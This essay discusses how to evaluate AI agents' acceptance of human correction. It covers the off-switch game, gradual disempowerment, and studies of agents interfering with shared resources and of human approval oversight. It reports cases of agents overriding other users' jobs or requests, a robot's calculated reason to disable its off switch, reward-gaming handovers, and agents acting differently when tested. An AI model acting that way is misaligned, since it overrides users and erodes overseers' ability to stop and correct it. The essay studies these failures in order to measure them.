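If an agent earns a bonus for handovers and then makes more of them, the training worked, but the agent hasn't necessarily become a better partner. Some researchers therefore evaluate agents on a measure they didn't reward. *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents* uses a yes-or-no measure of proactivity that doesn't depend on the training bonuses. In *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026), models earn rewards for working out other players' roles and influencing what they do, while the researchers record wins separately. If influence rises but wins don't, the model has learned to influence other players without playing better.

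The best measures are often impractical to run for millions of training steps because they require people, replays or solo runs. A designer can train on a handover count, which is easy to compute, and save the better measures for evaluation, though this means not training on the best measure available.

The evaluation measure must also have different weaknesses from the training measure. If an evaluator trained an agent on constructive handovers and then tested only how much worse the team did without the human, the onion detour would score well on both measures. Measuring selectivity or comparing the team with the agent's solo baseline would detect the problem.

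Even a separate measure loses its value if developers keep using it to choose between versions of an agent. If they train 50 versions with different bonuses and release the one with the highest selectivity, they have optimised selectivity too, and that version's score is probably inflated by luck. They should test it again in new kitchens with new people, and use those results only to report how well it does.

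## Judge what bypassing says about oversight

An agent could do well on handovers, selectivity and joint gain and still carry on after a person tells it to stop. Those measures mostly concern help, meaning work, information or access that improves the result. People responsible for an agent also correct it by forbidding a step, changing the goal or ending the job, and the agent should accept this even if its task would go better without the correction. Human oversight depends on correction, so an agent that gets by without help may still be under human control.

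### Needing help and accepting correction

Suppose an agent books business trips. It may or may not have the traveller's passport number on file, and it may or may not respect the traveller's objections.

| | Accepts correction | Doesn't accept correction |
|---|---|---|
| **Needs help** | Asks for the passport number, and drops a flight the traveller rules out | Asks for the passport number, then books the flight the traveller has just ruled out |
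| **Doesn't need help** | Books from its files without asking, but cancels as soon as the traveller objects | Books from its files without asking, and goes ahead after the traveller objects |

An agent that has to ask the traveller for the number it needs to book depends on them for every booking, but it may ignore everything else they say. If the agent has the number on file, it may never consult anyone and still be easy to stop. A log of bookings that nobody objected to can't show whether the company has that agent or one that also books from its files but would ignore an objection, because both leave identical records.

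The agent's need for the passport number gives the traveller some leverage, because the traveller can prevent the booking by withholding the number. But this works only until the agent has the number, and it can't make the agent choose a different flight. Changing the agent's choice requires directability, the ability to change what the agent is doing.

An agent can accept correction without obeying everyone. If a hotel emails the agent to cancel a flight, the agent should check with the traveller. It can also do what the traveller wants while pointing out that another flight is cheaper.

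### When deferring pays

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) ask in *The Off-Switch Game* when a robot would let a human switch it off if its only aim were to do what is best for that human. The robot is considering one action but doesn't know how much the human would value it. It can act at once, which bypasses the human; announce the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off; or switch itself off, which is worth 0.

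Say the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise.

| Robot's choice | If the action is good | If the action is bad | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Act at once** | +10 | −10 | 2 |
| **Wait for a human who never errs** | +10 | 0 | 6 |
| **Wait for a human who errs 40% of the time** | +6 | −4 | 2 |

Waiting for a human who never makes mistakes is worth 4 points more than acting, because the human blocks the action whenever it is bad. This advantage disappears if the human is wrong 40% of the time.

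More generally, if the robot is right with probability p and the human errs with probability e, acting is worth 10(2p − 1) and waiting is worth 10(p − e). Waiting is therefore better when e is less than 1 − p, meaning the human is less likely to be wrong than the robot. A robot that is 95% sure gets 9 from acting and only 8.5 from waiting for a human who errs 10% of the time, so it has a reason to disable its off switch.

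Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a perfectly rational human, waiting for the human's decision is never worse than acting or shutting down, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. The decision is useful because it shows whether the action is good. If the switch went off at random, waiting could never beat the better of acting and shutting down. The robot therefore has to treat a stop as evidence that it may be wrong.

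For a robot whose beliefs about the action's value follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², they derive

incentive to wait = σ² × sensitivity − |μ| × chance of being overruled

Sensitivity is how much more likely the human is to allow an action as its value rises, averaged over the robot's beliefs. The robot's incentive to defer to the human grows with the robot's uncertainty and shrinks if the human's choices have little to do with the action's value. The paper's example of such a human is a toddler riding alone to preschool in a self-driving car, which should not offer the toddler an off switch.

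Later papers relax some of these assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and shows that the robot's choice depends on five statistics. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the human first communicates a preference, and the robot uses it to estimate the human's utilities. If the human is not fully rational, the robot refrains from disabling its off switch only when it is uncertain about those utilities.

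### Why not leave deference to this calculation

The robot's 95% estimate may be wrong. If it is right only 70% of the time, acting is worth 4 and waiting is worth 6, but the robot still calculates 9 for acting and 8.5 for waiting, so it acts. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that an overconfident agent will be hard to correct, while one with too little confidence will be ineffective.

The calculation also assumes that a bad action loses as much as a good one gains. If a bad action loses 100 instead of 10, the robot that is correctly 95% sure gains 4.5 on average by acting and 8.05 by waiting for the same fallible human. This is a reason to consult someone before deleting a database even when a mistake is unlikely.

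A designer can also require the agent to defer instead of letting it decide each time whether deferring is worthwhile. A company can keep the publishing key, or train its agent to stop when told, just as many employers expect staff to stop work on request and argue afterwards. In the example with equal gains and losses, requiring deference loses half a point when the agent's 95% estimate is accurate and gains 2 points when the true figure is 70%. The requirement is therefore better on average if the agent is this overconfident in more than a fifth of such decisions.

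Requiring deference is technically harder than it sounds. Soares and others proposed in 2015 to adjust an agent's utility function so that it has no reason to resist shutdown. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write that, at best, this makes the agent indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off. They also cite a more encouraging result by Orseau and Armstrong, who found that some learning methods still learn the policy that would be best without interruptions, provided there are limits on how often people interrupt the agent.

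The game covers a single decision, and the robot can learn what the human wants only from the human. A robot with other sources might disable the switch, find out more and then decide for itself. We can use the numbers to explain why a capable agent might stop deferring, but not to predict whether a particular language model will, because nobody knows whether that model chooses by this kind of calculation.

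### Do people keep influence because they are needed?

The off-switch game concerns one person and one machine. A broader argument holds that people as a group have influence partly because institutions need their work, and that they could lose this influence without any agent ever refusing an order. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) summarises and criticises one version of this argument, *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025). In that version, AI replaces workers and then the people who make economic decisions. AI-generated content changes the culture, and the state comes to run on AI, effectively but without democratic participation. Each step may look reasonable, but institutions slowly stop serving people, and the change is practically irreversible.

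David Duvenaud, one of the paper's authors, told Robert Wiblin on the 80,000 Hours Podcast, "Life can only get so bad when you're needed." Duvenaud thinks Western states have treated people well for two or three centuries because the states needed them. In his view, once AI does the same work more cheaply, people can influence governments only through activism, and governments that restrict civil liberties may gain an advantage over those that don't.

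*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* objects that handing decisions to AI could be very good if the AI is aligned, because people are often selfish and incompetent, and an aligned system might increase our effective control. It also asks why people couldn't deal with the problems as they emerge, and rates gradual disempowerment as about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

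Jedlička objects that the argument includes only feedback that makes matters worse. People also notice what is happening to them, organise and resist. Jedlička expects serious social conflict over AI, perhaps before the most advanced systems arrive. That would make a smooth slide into powerlessness less likely, though it doesn't mean people would win.

Defenders reply that organisations, not individuals, deploy most AI. A system could faithfully serve a company or ministry that serves people less well than it appears to. This weakens the case for relying on alignment. Responding later also requires that people still have some leverage when they notice the problem.

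People can have influence without being needed, though. A retired shop owner who does no work there can still close the shop, because the law gives the owner that right. The argument is strongest where such rights depend on people's economic importance. Whether they do is a question about history and politics that testing an agent can't settle. An agent that bypasses a developer may be a small part of such a trend, but the bypassing isn't evidence that the developer has lost the authority to stop the agent.

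Artificially making agents need people wouldn't help oversight much either. The agent that routed every onion through a human to collect a bonus made the human indispensable, but the human had no say in what it did.

### Agents that act on other people's work

An agent can also bypass someone who isn't its user. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tests this with groups of agents that each serve a different user but share a resource. In one environment, 4 to 16 researchers each have an agent run a queue of jobs overnight. Together the jobs need more computing than the shared budget allows, and any agent can cancel or shrink any job, including other people's. The agents can message each other, so an agent can ask before changing someone else's job.

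GPT and Qwen agents killed or shrank others' jobs without agreement 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, on average. Claude Sonnet 5 did so 0.59 times per run, and Claude Opus 5 never did. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it, because the score counts the value of completed jobs. Someone who judged the teams only by their results would therefore tend to prefer runs in which agents didn't ask.

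Opus 5's restraint didn't carry over to another environment, where agents fill a shared food order or book a trip together. One user explicitly asks for something, such as only a side dish. In 72% of Opus 5's team runs, at least one agent made an edit that went against the request. For the other three models that Paliskara and colleagues report, the figure was between 65% and 77%.

Many of these requests failed because they arrived too late. In 94 to 99% of runs that ended in an order or booking, someone had sent the request to the agent that placed it, but the agent had received the message by then in only 47 to 67%. The final order met the request 56 to 68% of the time when the agent had the message, and 19 to 36% when it didn't. Paliskara and colleagues then reran failed cases with a rule that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages. With this rule, 73.1% of Opus 5's failed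 cases succeeded, compared with 45.5% when they were rerun without it. A test of how agents respond to correction therefore has to record when the agent received the correction, though late delivery can't explain the requests that agents read and still didn't fulfil.

These results show that current agents sometimes act on others' work without agreement, and that a team's score can hide this. They don't show how the agents treat a person who objects, because no people took part. Users were represented only by opening messages, and any agreement came from other agents. Claude Sonnet 5, one of the models tested, also judged whether there had been agreement, and nobody checked its judgements against human ones.

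### Who leads in ordinary conversations

In *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) analysed 249,834 conversations on Anthropic's Claude.ai from two weeks in April and May 2026. A language model rated each conversation on a five-point scale from the AI acting alone to complete human control. The human led and the AI assisted in 72% of conversations. The AI worked alone or with minimal human input in 18.2% of conversations overall, 58.7% of those about making presentations, and 4.9% of those about personal medical guidance.

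People also used the AI's output unchanged less often when the stakes were higher, in 13% of conversations with the highest stakes compared with 21% of those with the lowest. But substantial reworking peaked at 60% at the second-highest level of stakes and fell to 52% at the highest, while requests for explanations rose from 11% to 21%. Shao and colleagues describe this in one place as close scrutiny and in another as a possible weakening of oversight where it matters most. Either could be true, since a patient who asks what a diagnosis means may be checking it or just accepting it.

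Some of the conversations come close to testing how the AI responds to correction. When users responded to a problem by correcting a factual error, 76.8% of the conversations had a productive outcome. But such corrections help the AI give a better answer, so accepting them doesn't conflict with the task. The study doesn't cover what happens when a person wants something that gets in the way of the task.

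The 72% is also partly a result of how chatbots work, since the AI waits for another message after each reply. The sample excludes Claude Code and Cowork, products in which the AI can take many steps by itself. The ratings have also had little independent checking. The researchers revised the instructions for each rating until the model agreed with them on ten conversations from another dataset, but agreement on those ten is a weak guide to accuracy on other conversations.

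### What approvals and interruptions show

According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users of Claude Code, its multi-step coding agent, let it run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions. Users with 750 sessions of experience do so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupt it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving every step to watching and intervening. That fits both trends, but people who let an agent do more also have more to interrupt.

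The same data distinguish stops for help from stops for permission. When Claude Code stopped on its own, 12% of the stops were to request missing credentials or access, and 11% were to get approval or confirmation before acting. The most common reason, at 35%, was to offer a choice between approaches. On complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it. But Anthropic acknowledges that Claude Code may not stop at the right moments, and the figures don't cover what it did after an interruption.

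Even when an agent waits for approval, the human may not be paying attention. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of requests to carry out an action. That figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most of these requests are probably harmless and users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. But when Anthropic replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command in a practice environment, only 13.6% of 1,053 paid testers caught it. The share who caught it fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

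In the off-switch example, if a human approves 97% of good actions and 86% of bad ones, waiting is worth 5.82 − 3.44 = 2.38 points, only slightly more than the 2 points from acting at once. This is only an illustration, because the two percentages come from different groups and the testers had no projects of their own to protect. Still, an agent that asks for approval hundreds of times a day may get very little useful correction.

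Anthropic published the experiment to support replacing most of these requests with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. This change may well prevent more damage, but approval figures will be a weaker measure of human oversight because a program now makes most of the decisions they used to cover.

### Test correction directly

An evaluator can adapt the earlier methods to test whether an agent accepts correction. The procedures and numbers below are suggestions, not results.

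**The correction should lower the agent's reward.** An agent that aims only to pass tests will accept advice that helps it pass more. For example, a coding agent is told to make as many tests pass as possible. Partway through, the developer forbids any change to the payment module, which makes six of the tests impossible to pass. The evaluator replays the job from that point 100 times with the instruction and 100 times with a message that doesn't change the task. If the agent edits the module in 95 runs without the instruction and 12 with it, the instruction has a large effect, but the agent still disobeys in 12% of the runs that include it. A few runs should include an instruction that the agent ought to question because it comes from someone with no authority over the project.

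The evaluator asks the agent to stop at different points in the task, including just before it finishes, when stopping wastes the most work. The evaluator then counts how many more actions the agent takes after receiving the message and checks whether it resumes later without permission. If the agent has given parts of the job to other agents, it should stop them too. Some actions, such as moving a customer database, are unsafe to abandon halfway, so the evaluator should define an acceptable stopping point beforehand. A stop button that shuts down the software needs a separate test, because it can work even if the agent ignores every request to stop.

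**An evaluator can test whether the agent consults someone before an irreversible step.** In each job, the agent has all the information and access it needs to delete some old files, but the files are backed up in only half the jobs. If it asks first in 45 of 50 jobs without a backup and 10 of 50 with one, the difference is 0.90 − 0.20 = 0.70. This is the selectivity measure again, but here the jobs differ in how much harm a mistake would do instead of in who is better placed to act. The evaluator should also answer "no" in some runs, to check that the agent doesn't ask and then delete the files anyway. Choudhuri and colleagues' survey found that workers disagree about whether AI should take initiative, so the evaluator and the people responsible should decide together which steps the agent must ask about.

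Even if an agent consults someone in all 100 trials, its true failure rate could be as high as 3%. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of its agents' actions through its public API are irreversible. At that rate, about 80 of every 10,000 actions would be irreversible, and an agent with a 3% failure rate would take two or three of those without consulting anyone. An agent may also behave better in tests than in real use if it can tell them apart.

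### Why handover counts can't replace these tests

Obeying a correction can lower an agent's handover count. Suppose a human passes onions to an agent, three per soup, and tells it to stop after the second soup. An agent that stops has six handovers. One that ignores the request and makes five soups from onions already on the counter has 15, all of them constructive. The disobedient agent scores higher because the program follows objects, and stopping leaves it no object to follow.

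Training an agent to make more handovers could therefore leave its response to correction unchanged or make it worse. It would also be a mistake to infer from bypassing that an agent would resist correction. The Overcooked agents that left most of the students' onions on the counter had no way to receive an instruction to stop, so their results can't show whether they would have resisted one.

Bypassing can still affect oversight indirectly, by changing how well the human knows the work. A developer who writes part of the code is likely to know what it should do and may spot a bad change that someone who only clicks "approve" would miss. An evaluator could test this by planting mistakes in an agent's proposals over several months and comparing how many the developers catch when they share the work with how many they catch when they only review it.
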